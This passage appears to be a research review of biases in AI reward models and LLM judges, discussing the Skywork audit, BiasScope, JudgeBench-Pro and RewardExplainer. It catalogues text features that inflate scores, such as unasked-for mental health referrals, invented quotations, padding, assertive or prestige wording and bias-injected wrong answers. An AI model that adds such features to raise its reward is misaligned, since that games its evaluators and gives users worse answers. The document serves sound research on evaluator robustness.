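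A related attribute, a sentence on "what would change my view", raised scores even more, by between 1.7 and 3.1. Claude disliked Grok's rewrites but preferred Claude Haiku's 59% of the time, so the attribute did not meet the test for being undesirable. Saying what would change one's mind is good practice when giving an opinion, but it makes less sense in a response that has just denied having opinions. Claude's verdict may depend on which kind of response the rewriter started from.

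Technical asides in brackets raised the reward by 1.5 to 2.2 in answers about consciousness. In one printed pair, the user asks for a short answer, and the rewriter adds three bracketed glosses, one of which explains "patterns and algorithms" by mentioning statistical models and learned weights. This looks like a narrow case of the known bias towards jargon. The judge preferred answers without the asides, though fairly mildly, with win rates of 0.26 to 0.39 for the answers that had them. Some readers might welcome an explanation of an unfamiliar term, but the printed glosses mostly restate an easy phrase in harder words.

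Adding "Hope this helps!" to the end of a Python answer raised Skywork's score by about 0.9, which converts to a 71% preference rate. This result is one of the most consistent in the study because the attribute specifies the exact words. Claude split evenly, probably because it called most of the pairs ties, so the sign-off counts as a preference rather than a bias. A developer might still want to know about it, since a gain that large for three words with no content could teach a model to end every answer that way.

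### Advice that the user did not ask for

The largest of the ten confirmed effects comes from a sentence suggesting that the user speak to a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. When users asked for a response affirming a conspiracy theory, adding this sentence raised the reward by 2.5 to 3.2. The average increase, 2.8, converts to a 94% probability that the response with the sentence is preferred. Praising the user's vigilance and encouraging the user to collect evidence, both ways of flattering the user's suspicions, had weaker effects in the same topic.

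The higher score for this sort of flattery fits what Fein and colleagues found on factual questions. When they took questions that Skywork-V2-8B could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user, the reward model favored the user's answer 31% of the time. But praising the user's vigilance raised the score by only 0.2 to 1.05, much less than the referral did, so agreeing with a conspiracy theorist is evidently not the way to raise this reward model's score most.

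For unethical requests, adding a three- or four-step checklist for reporting the behaviour to the police or the platform raised the reward by 2.1, 1.8 or 0.6, depending on which model rewrote the response. The 0.6 came from Grok's rewrites and has a margin of error of ±0.76, so the effect there may be zero. The checklist would suit a victim or a witness, but these users are asking how to cheat in an exam or sneak into a concert. Claude chose the version with the checklist in 12 to 33% of pairs.

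The attribute about mistakes that get people caught is worse, because describing those mistakes can help people avoid them. One user asks how to get into a cinema without paying. The original response refuses. The rewritten one also refuses but adds that people give themselves away by acting nervous near the ticket takers.

### How far the rewriters disagree

Averaged over all 17 attributes, GPT-5 mini's edits raised the reward by 2.0, Claude Haiku's by 1.3 and Grok's by 0.8. GPT-5 mini produced the largest gain for 12 of the 17, compared with about six expected by chance. This is probably because Wang and colleagues used only GPT-5 mini during the search, to save money. An attribute survived the early rounds if GPT-5 mini's edits scored well, even if the other models' edits would not have.

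The validation step used all three rewriters but pooled their results, so a very large gain with one rewriter could be enough for an attribute to pass. That is probably how long TikTok bullets reached the final test. In a new audit, switching rewriters between rounds would be safer and cost no more. The figures for Claude Haiku and Grok also give better estimates of each effect's size, because the early rounds did not select attributes based on those figures.

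The rewriters' average gains are closer when the attribute leaves them little to compose, as with triple spaces, "Hope this helps!", the promise of objective analysis, the short quotation and the mental health referral. The averages differ more when the description only sets a theme. "Uses the vocabulary of cognitive psychology" gained 2.22 with GPT-5 mini and 0.24 with Grok, and a silent variant of each TikTok idea gained 3.06 and 0.01, respectively. An attribute stated in plain language may be too vague to have a single effect, because two rewriters can follow the same description and produce quite different text for the reward model to score.

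The correlation of about 0.5 between any two rewriters overstates their agreement on single responses. It compares changes in reward, and both changes subtract the score of the same original response. If that original scored unusually low, almost any edit will look like a large gain with both rewriters, so part of the correlation comes from the shared original rather than the attribute.

### A reward for saying more than "I can't help with that"

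Low-scoring original responses create another problem. Wang and colleagues print three randomly chosen pairs for each of five attributes. The quotation, the mental health referral and the mistakes that get people caught normally add a sentence or clause. In eight of the nine pairs for these three attributes, the original response is a refusal or says that the chatbot cannot verify the claim. Three of those eight originals are five words long.

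The rewriters had instructions to keep the length about the same, but that is impossible when adding a sentence to a five-word refusal. In one pair, the referral lengthens the response from 5 words to 18. The reward model may therefore be rewarding refusals for adding anything at all, almost regardless of content. This interpretation is based on nine examples, which are too few to show how common such refusals are in the test set.

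Rewriting each response twice, as in RATE, would not remove the problem, because the second rewrite would delete the added sentence and leave a bare refusal again.

A better control would be to add a neutral sentence, such as "This is a widely discussed subject," with the same length and position as the real addition. The attribute's effect would then be the reward for the response with the real addition minus the reward for the response with the neutral sentence. Suppose a bare refusal scores −8.0, the refusal with a neutral sentence −5.6, and the refusal with a referral −5.2. The referral seems to add 2.8, but 2.4 of that comes from adding a sentence at all and only 0.4 from the referral itself. No sentence is perfectly neutral, so the test would need several. An easier first step would be to sort the existing pairs by whether the original was a refusal and compare the average gains.

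"Hope this helps!" is nearly a neutral sentence, and adding it to answers about Python raised the score by 0.9. If an empty addition raised scores as much in other topics, it would account for most of the gain from an invented quotation or a claim to "continuously learn", but for only a third of the gain from the mental health referral. The comparison is rough because the responses about Python are mostly real answers, and an extra sentence could raise the score more after a bare refusal.

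Extra text doesn't always raise the reward. Grok's silent variants of TikTok ideas added material to every idea without raising it, and its sentences about common mistakes raised it by only 0.12. Triple spaces add no words, yet they raise the reward by more than 1. Skywork-V2-8B doesn't simply favour length, either. Fein and colleagues found only a mild correlation of 0.27 between length and reward across the varied prompts of *RewardBench 2*. But this correlation is weak evidence about very short refusals, where a second sentence may matter much more than a tenth paragraph does in a long response.

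If the reward model favours fuller refusals, people may well prefer them too. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate different ways of handling a risky request. Flat refusals got the worst ratings. The best-liked alternative to full compliance was a vague answer that gave general information without usable details, which reduced negative reactions by more than half. The reward model's preference for fuller refusals would then be partly sensible, and its mistake would be rewarding irrelevant or harmful additions as much as useful ones.

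In the same study, however, Zheng and colleagues also scored the responses with five reward models, two of them older Skywork versions. Several of the five ranked the flat refusal highest when the prompt stated a malicious motive. A general preference for refusals with added content is therefore more plausible for questions about conspiracy theories and made-up events than for openly unethical requests.

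Their participants also preferred full compliance regardless of the requester's motive. Human raters might therefore vote for the sentence about mistakes that get people caught, for reasons that no developer would want to train on.

### Whether a mental health referral is a fault

The referral is the largest of the ten biases and the one whose undesirability is most open to dispute. Claude rejected it in roughly four pairs out of five. Wang and colleagues presumably also considered it undesirable, since they removed by hand any candidate they did not. In the three printed prompts, users ask the chatbot to confirm that contrails are a cover for population control, that a shadow government stole an election and that the rapper Tupac Shakur is alive in Cuba. None of them mentions distress, and most people who ask such things would probably find the referral condescending.

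In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) worked with psychologists and psychiatrists on seven criteria for replies to people who show signs of psychosis. A reply is at fault if it fails to suggest professional help, describes the user's beliefs as symptoms, or challenges those beliefs. By these criteria, adding the referral improves the printed reply about the stolen election, but the original reply is already at fault for calling the claim a conspiracy theory that lacks credible evidence. However, the criteria apply to delusions and hallucinations, and believing a popular rumour is neither.

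A correct referral can still be badly delivered. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional users, summarises clinical guidance, which is to acknowledge the person's distress, explore how the beliefs affect their feelings and behaviour, avoid bluntly confronting the beliefs or going along with them, and steer the person towards care. A chatbot that says "I can't help with that" and gives a referral does only the last of these. In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), mental health professionals generally supported referrals by chatbots, but many users found generic ones dismissive or couldn't access the help offered.

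The referral is therefore wrong in some conversations and right in others, and an average over the whole topic cannot show whether the reward model distinguishes between them. A more informative test would pair prompts that express the same belief, one from a curious user and one from a user who is frightened and has stopped sleeping. A good reward model would raise the referral's score only for the frightened user. If Skywork-V2-8B adds nearly 3 points in both cases, it is rewarding the referral regardless of who is asking.

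## The BiasScope search for biases in LLM judges

BiasScope, which Lai and colleagues published in February 2026, uses a larger language model to look for biases in an LLM judge's explanations of its own mistakes. The Skywork search had to infer the reasons for a reward model's scores from ranked responses, because those scores come without explanations.

Lai and colleagues ran the search on seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, because running it on commercial models would have cost too much.

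### Pairs with a known right answer

BiasScope looks for candidate biases in RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse response. It then tests the candidates on a second dataset, JudgeBench, which Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built from exam, logic, mathematics and coding questions whose answers a program can check.

JudgeBench has 620 pairs of answers, each with one right answer and one wrong one. To make the first batch, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question reliably will also struggle to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Since the same model wrote both answers in a pair, a judge gets few clues from their style. Tan and colleagues caution that the GPT-4o pairs may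 be unusually hard for GPT-4o itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers in the second batch.

### From a mistake to a named bias

BiasScope starts with a library of seven known biases. The judge may favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, appeals to authority, or a positive or negative tone. It may also favour answers credited to a famous model, answers described as already polished, and answers that reach the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. The larger model, called the teacher, is Qwen2.5-72B. Each round has six steps:

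1. The teacher rewrites the worse response in each RewardBench pair to show one bias from the library, chosen at random. It has instructions to leave the final answer unchanged and, unless the bias concerns length, to keep the length about the same.
2. The judge picks the better response and gives its reasoning. Only the pairs it gets wrong go forward.
3. The judge explains its wrong choice again, comparing the two responses directly. The idea is that defending a mistake brings out more of the bias behind it.
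4. The teacher reads the pair and both explanations, and decides whether a cognitive bias caused the mistake. If so, it names and defines the bias.
5. The teacher compares the new biases with one another and with the library, and drops near-duplicates.
6. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench to show each remaining candidate. If the judge's error rate is higher than on the original pairs, the candidate joins the library.

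The search runs for up to four rounds, and each round can inject the biases that earlier rounds added.

The extra explanation in step 3 adds few biases, raising the number found from 25 to 27 for one judge and from 43 to 48 for another. A judge's explanation of its own choice may also be wrong. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier work in which judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the choice by praising surface form. In BiasScope, the explanation only suggests a candidate bias, which is kept only if it passes the test in step 6. The method can therefore tolerate some false explanations, as long as that test is strict.

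### New biases and new names for old ones

Researchers had already listed many judge biases. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 12. Zhou and colleagues tested 12, including authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness and concreteness. The table compares ten of the BiasScope biases with these earlier ones.

| Bias | What the judge favours | Nearest known bias |
|---|---|---|
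| Novelty | New or unusual ideas over familiar ones that work as well | None close |
| Exact match | Answers that repeat the wording of a source or reference | None close |
| Plausibility | Believable content, even when the task calls for fiction | None close |
| Moral licensing | Harmful help that comes with ethical warnings | None close |
| Stereotype | Answers that challenge a stereotype instead of answering the question | None close |
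| Actionability | Claims to be able to act, such as adding a calendar reminder | None close |
| Fictional information | Detailed inventions over saying that no answer exists | Concreteness |
| Elaboration | Extra detail that adds nothing | Length |
| Formatting | Text laid out in the expected way | Attractive formatting |
| False authority | Confident claims with no basis | Authority, assertiveness |

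The fictional information and actionability biases resemble two results from the Skywork search, the rewards for invented quotations and for claiming to "continuously learn". The two searches found these similar faults using different methods and in different kinds of scorer.

JudgeBench is poorly suited to testing several of the newer biases. In a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, the teacher has little opportunity to add harmful advice with an ethical warning, or a promise to update someone's calendar. Exact match bias is puzzling because the judge's prompt contains only the question and two answers, with no reference answer to match. Lai and colleagues present it as one of two representative examples but give no error rate for it.

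Many of the other names are less informative. Qwen3-8B's list has both "educational value bias" and "educational bias", as well as "action bias" and "actionable information bias", so the merging step evidently missed some near-duplicates. Some names describe a single mistake, such as "algorithm misidentification bias", which comes from a case in which the judge mistook two simple prime-number tests for a different algorithm, the Sieve of Eratosthenes.

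Qwen2.5-1.5B's list also contains opposites, such as supposed preferences for both simple and complex explanations, and for both concise and elaborate answers. A judge could have each preference in different situations. But if its errors increase whether the teacher simplifies a wrong answer or complicates it, the rewriting itself may be the cause. This is more likely because the teacher is told to ensure "clarity, logical flow, persuasiveness" in every rewrite, whatever the bias. The rewriting also removes a safeguard in JudgeBench, since the two answers in a pair no longer come from the same model.

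The wording of the prompts probably affected the names of the biases too. Unlike the Skywork search, BiasScope's prompt explicitly asks for a cognitive bias, and the teacher responded with terms from psychology textbooks, such as confirmation bias, hindsight bias and optimism bias. The prompt also includes length bias as a worked example.

In a side experiment, Lai and colleagues restarted the search on three judges with five social biases in the library, including gender and racial stereotypes, and ran one round. The search found almost no further social biases, which they take as a sign that social biases hardly affect the judges. But the prompt asks for cognitive biases, which could easily produce the same result. Length bias appeared in the lists for all three judges, with its definition copied word for word from the example in the prompt.

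### Error rates before and after

BiasScope found 14 to 48 validated biases in each judge. The error rates in the table are for JudgeBench, and the "after" column is an average over all of that judge's validated biases.

| Judge | Validated biases | Error before | Error after | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% | 4.5 |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% | 5.4 |
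| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% | 5.8 |

The average rise is 6.9 points. The counts are slightly higher than the number of new biases found, at least for Qwen3-8B, because its 14 biases include length bias, one of the seven that the search started with.

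Mathematics had the largest average rise in error rate, 11.1 points, against 5.5 to 6.8 in the other three subjects. It also had the lowest initial error rates, so Lai and colleagues conclude that bias has more influence on easier tasks. A simpler possible explanation is that rewriting an answer just makes the judge guess more often, which moves its error rate towards 50%. A subject that starts at 32%, the average for mathematics, then has more room to rise than one that starts at 45%.

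On coding questions, the judges' average error rate rose from 47.5% to 54.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's reached 61.5%. Guessing can't push the expected error rate above 50%, so confusion doesn't fully explain these results, which suggest that the judges preferred the rewritten wrong answers. However, JudgeBench has only 90 mathematics pairs and 73 coding pairs, according to *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026), so one changed verdict moves a judge's error rate in either subject by more than a percentage point.

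### Corrected answers and longer answers

Lai and colleagues had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, compare the final answers in each pair to see how often the teacher had accidentally corrected a wrong answer. In the original data, 40 of 610 supposedly wrong answers (6.6%) matched the right one, compared with 157 of 1,838 (8.5%) after rewriting. Accidental corrections can therefore account for at most about 2 points of the average rise in the error rate, even if the judge chose every corrected answer. This is reassuring for the average, but some individual biases raised the error rate by less than 2 points.

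Length is a bigger problem, because in a test on RewardBench the teacher's rewrites were nearly a third longer than the originals, despite instructions to keep the length the same. Lai and colleagues cut the rewrites back to about the original length and ran two judges again. They did the same with rewrites meant to show only length bias.

| Worse response | Llama-3.1-8B error | Mistral-7B error |
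|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| Rewritten to show various biases | 46.4% | 54.7% |
| The same, cut to length | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Rewritten to be longer | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| The same, cut to length | 24.6% | 29.9% |

The various biases raised the error rate by about 21 points on average before cutting and by 2.2 points after. With the length rewrites, the error rate after cutting was 2.5 points below the original. Lai and colleagues take the remaining 2.2 points as evidence that the biases work through more than length.

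The effect apart from length is probably larger than 2.2 points, because cutting off the end of a response also makes it worse. The length rewrites were cut off too, so comparing the other biases with them roughly accounts for this. By that comparison, the other biases add 4.7 points. The estimate is only approximate because the length rewrites lost about half their text, while the others lost less than a third. Asking the teacher to shorten its rewrites, so that each still had an ending, would have been a better test.

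These figures also can't be applied directly to JudgeBench, where length may matter less. Lai and colleagues later built a harder benchmark from JudgeBench, in which the rewritten answers are only 8.4% longer than the originals.

### A validation rule without a significance test

A candidate can pass by luck because any rise in the error rate counts. Even if it has no effect on the judge's preferences, rewriting the answers will change some verdicts. Each change is as likely to turn a right verdict wrong as the reverse, so the error rate will rise for about half of all ineffective candidates, and they will pass.

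An error rate near 40%, measured on 620 pairs, has a standard error of about 2 points. The judge sees the same questions before and after, so the uncertainty in the change depends on how many verdicts flip:

standard error of the change ≈ √(share of verdicts that flip / number of pairs)

If a rewrite flips 10% of verdicts, the standard error is 1.3 points. The share could be much higher. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that swapping the order of the answers in JudgeBench changed 37% of Qwen3-8B's verdicts and 40% of Llama-3.1-8B's, while judging a subset of 100 pairs again in the same order changed none. If a rewrite also flips 37%, the standard error is 2.4 points.

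The results for Qwen3-8B, the only judge with a figure for every validated bias, show how much this matters:

| Bias | Rise in error, in points |
|---|---|
| Elaboration | 10.1 |
| Educational | 10.1 |
| Accuracy (false precision) | 9.7 |
| Educational value | 9.0 |
| Explanation | 8.4 |
| Length | 6.8 |
| Confirmation | 6.1 |
| Information | 5.6 |
| Actionable information | 5.2 |
| Numerical | 4.2 |
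| Formatting | 3.9 |
| Action | 3.8 |
| Stereotype | 0.8 |
| Moral licensing | 0.4 |

Moral licensing passed in the first round with an error rate of 37.1%, compared with 36.7% on the original pairs. But the rate on the original pairs varied slightly between rounds, and it was also 37.1% in the third and fourth. If the search had proposed moral licensing two rounds later, the same result would have failed. The list of biases discovered in Qwen3-8B also includes novelty bias and optimism bias, but they are not among those with test results.

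To pass an ordinary test at the 5% level, a rise would have to be about 2.5 points if 10% of verdicts flip, and 4.8 points if 37% do. Between nine and 12 of the 14 biases would pass, before correcting for the number of candidates tried. Most of the strongest biases are versions of a preference for answers that explain more. The two with no close precedent, stereotype and moral licensing, are the weakest.

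Proper statistical tests would have taken almost no extra work, because the verdicts already existed. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared 18 judges on common benchmarks, using paired tests and a correction for multiple comparisons. On sets of 300 to 1,350 items, differences of up to 6.6 points between judges were not significant.

The lenient rule also makes the number of biases hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the judge closest to guessing, yielded the most, and the count falls as the Qwen2.5 models get larger. Lai and colleagues infer that stronger judges are more stable. But a weak judge also makes more mistakes, so the teacher gets more explanations and proposes more candidates, and half of the useless ones will pass. More data also produces more mistakes and more candidates, which complicates their finding that it reveals more biases. One round on a quarter of another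 dataset, RM-Bench, found 11 to 14 biases per judge, compared with 21 to 27 on the whole dataset.

The search tends to run out of new biases, but that doesn't mean it has found them all. For Qwen3-8B, no candidate passed in the fourth round, probably because the merging step had left almost nothing to test. If the round had tested five ineffective candidates, there would have been only about a 1 in 32 chance that all five failed.

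### Reasons to think the effects are real

The average rise of 6.9 points is too large to be luck. If every candidate bias were ineffective, the ones that passed would show an average rise of about 0.8 standard errors, which is 1 to 2 points here. So the rewrites do fool the judges, but it's unclear how much of the effect comes from the named biases and how much from persuasive rewriting of any kind. A control in which the teacher rewrote the wrong answers without being given a bias would have helped to separate the two.

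Lai and colleagues expected a weaker teacher to inject more spurious biases, so they repeated the search on two judges with GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B as teachers. The larger teacher found 19 biases in each judge, and the smaller one found nine and 17. Even the smaller teacher's rewrites raised the error rate by 6.3 points on average. The effects are therefore less likely to come from a clumsy teacher, but a more capable teacher may simply write more persuasively. The number of biases also doesn't rise steadily with the teacher's ability, since the older Qwen2.5-72B found 29 and 27.

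They also used the biases to improve two judges. They had the teacher inject the biases into UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. Then they trained the judges by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

| Training data | Mistral-7B error on RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B error on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 14.3% | 21.5% |
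| Original UltraFeedback | 20.6% | 23.2% |
| UltraFeedback with injected biases | 13.3% | 20.3% |

With the injected biases, training helped the judges slightly instead of harming them. Most of the improvement was in reasoning, where Mistral-7B's error rate fell from 10.9% to 5.1%, but its error rate on safety questions rose from 13.6% to 20.2%. The benefit could come from training on more tempting wrong answers in general, so it is stronger evidence for the method than for any one bias. The gains over the untrained judges are also small compared with an unexplained difference within the paper. The untrained Mistral-7B errs on 14.3% of RewardBench in this experiment, but on 34.7% in the length test.

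The third piece of evidence is that biases found in a very small judge also mislead much larger ones.

### JudgeBench-Pro

To build the JudgeBench-Pro benchmark, Lai and colleagues had each of ten biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B injected into the wrong answer of all 620 JudgeBench pairs, making 6,200 variants. They showed every variant to Qwen3-32B with the answers in both orders and kept the 1,341 that it got wrong both times. Four researchers checked these by hand and removed 163 in which the two answers agreed, leaving 1,178 pairs.

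The manual check was necessary because it removed 163 pairs, 12% of those that had fooled Qwen3-32B. As expected, this share was higher than the 8.5% of matching answers in the earlier sample of rewrites, since a judge is more likely to choose a "wrong" answer when that answer is actually right.

| Model | Error on JudgeBench | Error on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
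| Kimi K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

The average rise is 25.9 points. GPT-4o's error rate of 74.7% can't come from guessing, so it must systematically prefer the wrong answers in this set. Rewrites that cause errors in Qwen3-32B often cause them in a model from another company too, which is the best evidence that BiasScope finds weaknesses that judges share.

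The set can't show how often such biases mislead a judge in practice, because it contains only variants that had already fooled one judge twice. GPT-4o's 74.7% error rate on the set amounts to 880 errors. If it had also erred on 28% of the 5,022 variants that were left out, its error rate over all 6,200 would be about 37%, the same as on JudgeBench. Nobody has reported its actual error rate over all 6,200, but the published results are compatible with injections that do little harm on average and a lot in selected cases.

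Selection also favours difficult questions. Qwen3-32B probably got some of the original pairs wrong too, and their variants could pass the filter even if the injected bias had no effect. Other models are likely to do badly on the same questions. Lai and colleagues compare JudgeBench-Pro with the whole of JudgeBench, so the 25.9-point difference reflects both the biases and the harder questions. Running the five models on the original versions of the 1,178 pairs would separate the two effects. One question can also supply up to ten variants, so the set is less varied than one built from 1,178 different questions.

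Doubao-Seed-1.6, a ByteDance model, was affected far less than the others. Its error rate rose from 19.4% to 30.5% on knowledge questions and from 6.8% to 21.9% in mathematics. On logic puzzles it fell from 5.3% to 2.0%, perhaps because a judge that can solve a puzzle itself has little need to rely on how an answer is written.

No one appears to have published JudgeBench-Pro results for models released in 2026, although other benchmarks have tested some of them for authority, confidence and formatting biases. On the original JudgeBench, these newer models do much better than the models in the table. Subramanian used the 350 pairs written by GPT-4o and found error rates of 5.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 6.9% for GPT-5.6 when both reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, the error rate was 15.6% for GPT-5.6 and 29.9% for the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5. Reasoning similarly cut the error rate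 of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, from 34.4% to 16.0%.

The preference for elaborate answers, the best supported of the BiasScope findings, persists. On RM-Bench, GPT-5.6 without reasoning was 11.3 points less accurate when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one than when the right answer was.

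## Training a model to explain a reward model's scores

BiasScope could start from a judge's own explanation of its mistakes, but a reward model outputs only a number. *RewardExplainer*, which Jingyi He, Nier Wu and colleagues posted in September 2026, trains a second language model to explain the scores. It reads a prompt and two scored responses, then writes short reasons why one scored higher, such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity". Each reason names an attribute that a rewriter can add or remove, so comparing the reward model's scores before and after the edit can show whether the reason is right.

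### A forerunner with 15 preset attributes

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) had already explained scores by editing responses. It used a fixed list of 15 attributes, including assertiveness, verbosity, harmlessness and appropriateness, which covers politeness. For each attribute, GPT-4o rewrote the higher-scoring response in a pair to make it worse and the lower-scoring one to make it better. If an edit reversed the reward model's preference, the attribute counted as relevant to that preference. The share of reversals across many pairs shows how sensitive a reward model is to each attribute.

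Searches that use a preset list of attributes can still find unexpected biases. Some responses to harmful questions said little more than "What do you mean?", and GPT-4o often made them less polite by inserting "the hell". It chose those words itself, since the list specified only appropriateness. Jiang and colleagues collected 110 of these pairs and scored them with five reward models. The oldest type of model scored the rude version higher up to 75% of the time, and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model still did so in 15% of pairs.

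The method can report only on the 15 attributes. It also told GPT-4o to make the response better or worse overall as well as on the chosen attribute, so a reversal may reflect a general change in quality. *RewardExplainer* lets the explainer give reasons in its own words and tells the rewriter not to correct mistakes or improve anything else.

### One pair through the procedure

One printed example uses RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model with 7 billion parameters. A user asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. One response uses numbered steps to reach v = 24. The other gives only v = 4 and states 95% confidence. Both are wrong, but the reward model scores the worked answer 4.81 and the bare one 2.39. That gap converts to a 92% chance that people prefer the worked answer.

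The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The explainer proposes reasons for the gap. One is that the winning response explains the solution step by step.
2. Another language model checks that the winner has this attribute and that the loser lacks it or has less of it. It also marks the phrases that show the attribute, so that the rewriter knows where to edit.
3. The rewriter adds a step-by-step explanation to the losing response. Its score rises by 1.31.
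4. The rewriter removes the step-by-step explanation from the winning response. Its score falls by 3.59.
5. Both scores moved in the predicted direction, so the reason passes.

Two other reasons passed: restating the equation before solving it (+0.72 and −0.47) and simplifying each step before moving on (+0.80 and −1.00). This reward model evidently gives higher scores to answers that look worked through, even when the working is wrong.

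The team first fine-tuned the explainer on 4,825 pairs with reasons written by GPT-4o. They then had it propose several sets of reasons for each of 4,000 pairs and ran the two-way test on them. For each pair, they used the reasons that passed as the preferred output and an equal number that failed as the rejected output. They then trained the explainer on these preferences with DPO, the method Lai and colleagues used to retrain judges, to make it more likely to give reasons that pass.

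Testing in both directions partly solves the problem with single rewrites. A rewriter that polishes every response it edits will raise the winner's score as well as the loser's, so the reason fails. The test offers less protection when adding an attribute also changes the substance. In another printed example, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the losing response says both that cattle have wings and that they can't fly. The reason under test was that the winner answers directly before giving context. The rewriter therefore put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, which made the response more direct but also clearer about the facts, and the score rose by 2.7.

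### How often the reasons pass

The team tested three explainers, with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters, on 300 new pairs for each reward model. The table shows the share of reasons that passed in both directions. GPT-4o picked the preset attributes, three for each pair, from Jiang and colleagues' list.

| Reward model | Preset attributes | GPT-4o's own reasons | Explainers before DPO | Explainers after DPO |
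|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 21% | 36% | 32–33% | 44–48% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 35% | 25–28% | 38–41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 36–40% | 43–45% |

Training on the reward model's reactions adds 5 to 16 points, and three training runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same pass rate. But more than half of the reasons still fail.

The reasons do much better on an easier test, in which a language model sees one reason and the two responses and picks the response it thinks scored higher. It was right 82 to 92% of the time. Most reasons therefore describe a real difference between the responses, but fewer than half describe one that was shown to change the reward, so the explainer's output is best treated as guesses to test.

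A pass is also weak evidence on its own because, as in BiasScope, any change in the right direction counts. If edits shifted scores up or down at random, a quarter of reasons would pass. Useless reasons may pass less often than that, since some probably fail because the attribute doesn't fit the pair or the rewriter can't make the edit. The team didn't test deliberately irrelevant reasons, so it is hard to know how far above chance 45% is. The explainers may also have learned which reasons suit the rewriter, because GPT-5.4 mini made the edits for training and the closely related GPT-5 mini made them for the test.

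### Six suspect attributes in RM-Mistral-7B

To look for biases, the team ran the explainer on 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a reason only if it passed the two-way test and the reward model had given the higher score to the response that people rejected. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the remaining reasons into six attributes, which the paper calls mechanisms.

The paper illustrates all six with one question. A user says that a model's accuracy used to be 68%, should be about 70% after an update, and varies by about 2 percentage points between runs, then asks what performance to expect. The plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

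| Attribute | How the answer changes |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the answer in a second, longer sentence starting "In other words" |
| Polished prestige style | "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%." |
| Contextual mirroring | Opens by restating the earlier 68% and the expected improvement |
| Scope broadening | Adds that precision and recall are other ways to look at performance |
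| Assertive decisiveness | "You should expect around 70% accuracy." |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" that the result will be close to 70% |

Human choices are a better standard than the single reference judge in the evolutionary search, but people choose between whole responses. If they rejected an answer because it was wrong, every attribute that raised its score becomes a suspected bias, including harmless ones such as numbered steps. GPT-5.5 then decided which attributes were unrelated to quality.

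The larger problem is that the paper gives no effect size for any of the six attributes. Neither the main text nor the appendix on bias discovery reports an average change in reward, and the table's example answers have no scores. Padding could raise the reward by 0.1 points or by 3. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 50 pairs support each attribute. If RM-Mistral-7B's scores conflicted with human preferences on a quarter of them, all six attributes would be based on about a dozen pairs. The paper tests the explainer's reasons only on the pairs they came from, whereas Wang and colleagues used new pairs for their final test.

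Several of the six were also easy to predict from how the team trained the explainer. The prompt for writing reasons lists possible "shortcuts" that a reward model might wrongly reward: length, redundancy, formatting, structure, prestige language, confidence and validation. Padding, prestige style and assertiveness closely match entries on that list, and mirroring the user's feelings is a form of validation.

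About a fifth of the training pairs also came from two collections of known biases: the set that Bharadwaj and colleagues built around their five features, and PreferenceHack. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (Chai, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) introduced PreferenceHack, using GPT-4o mini to make wrong answers longer, more structured or more positive. An explainer trained on these pairs will tend to describe a reward model's scores in terms of the biases in its training data. Of the six attributes, only scope broadening and quantified uncertainty are not named in the prompt or these collections. Quantified uncertainty is the most surprising of the six, since scope broadening is partly a matter of length.

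Separate evidence on the same reward model suggests that the prestige label is too broad. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called RewardHackBench, which includes legal answers paired with flawed versions of about the same length. RM-Mistral-7B scored the plain answer above one in heavier legal jargon in 85.5% of pairs. It may still score "anticipate" above "expect", but it doesn't reward every kind of writing that sounds expert.

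### Firm wording and precise hedging

Assertive decisiveness and quantified uncertainty seem like opposites, so if both can raise a score, "confidence bias" is a misleading name. At least three features need separate tests: firm wording, doubt expressed in words, and confidence expressed as a number.

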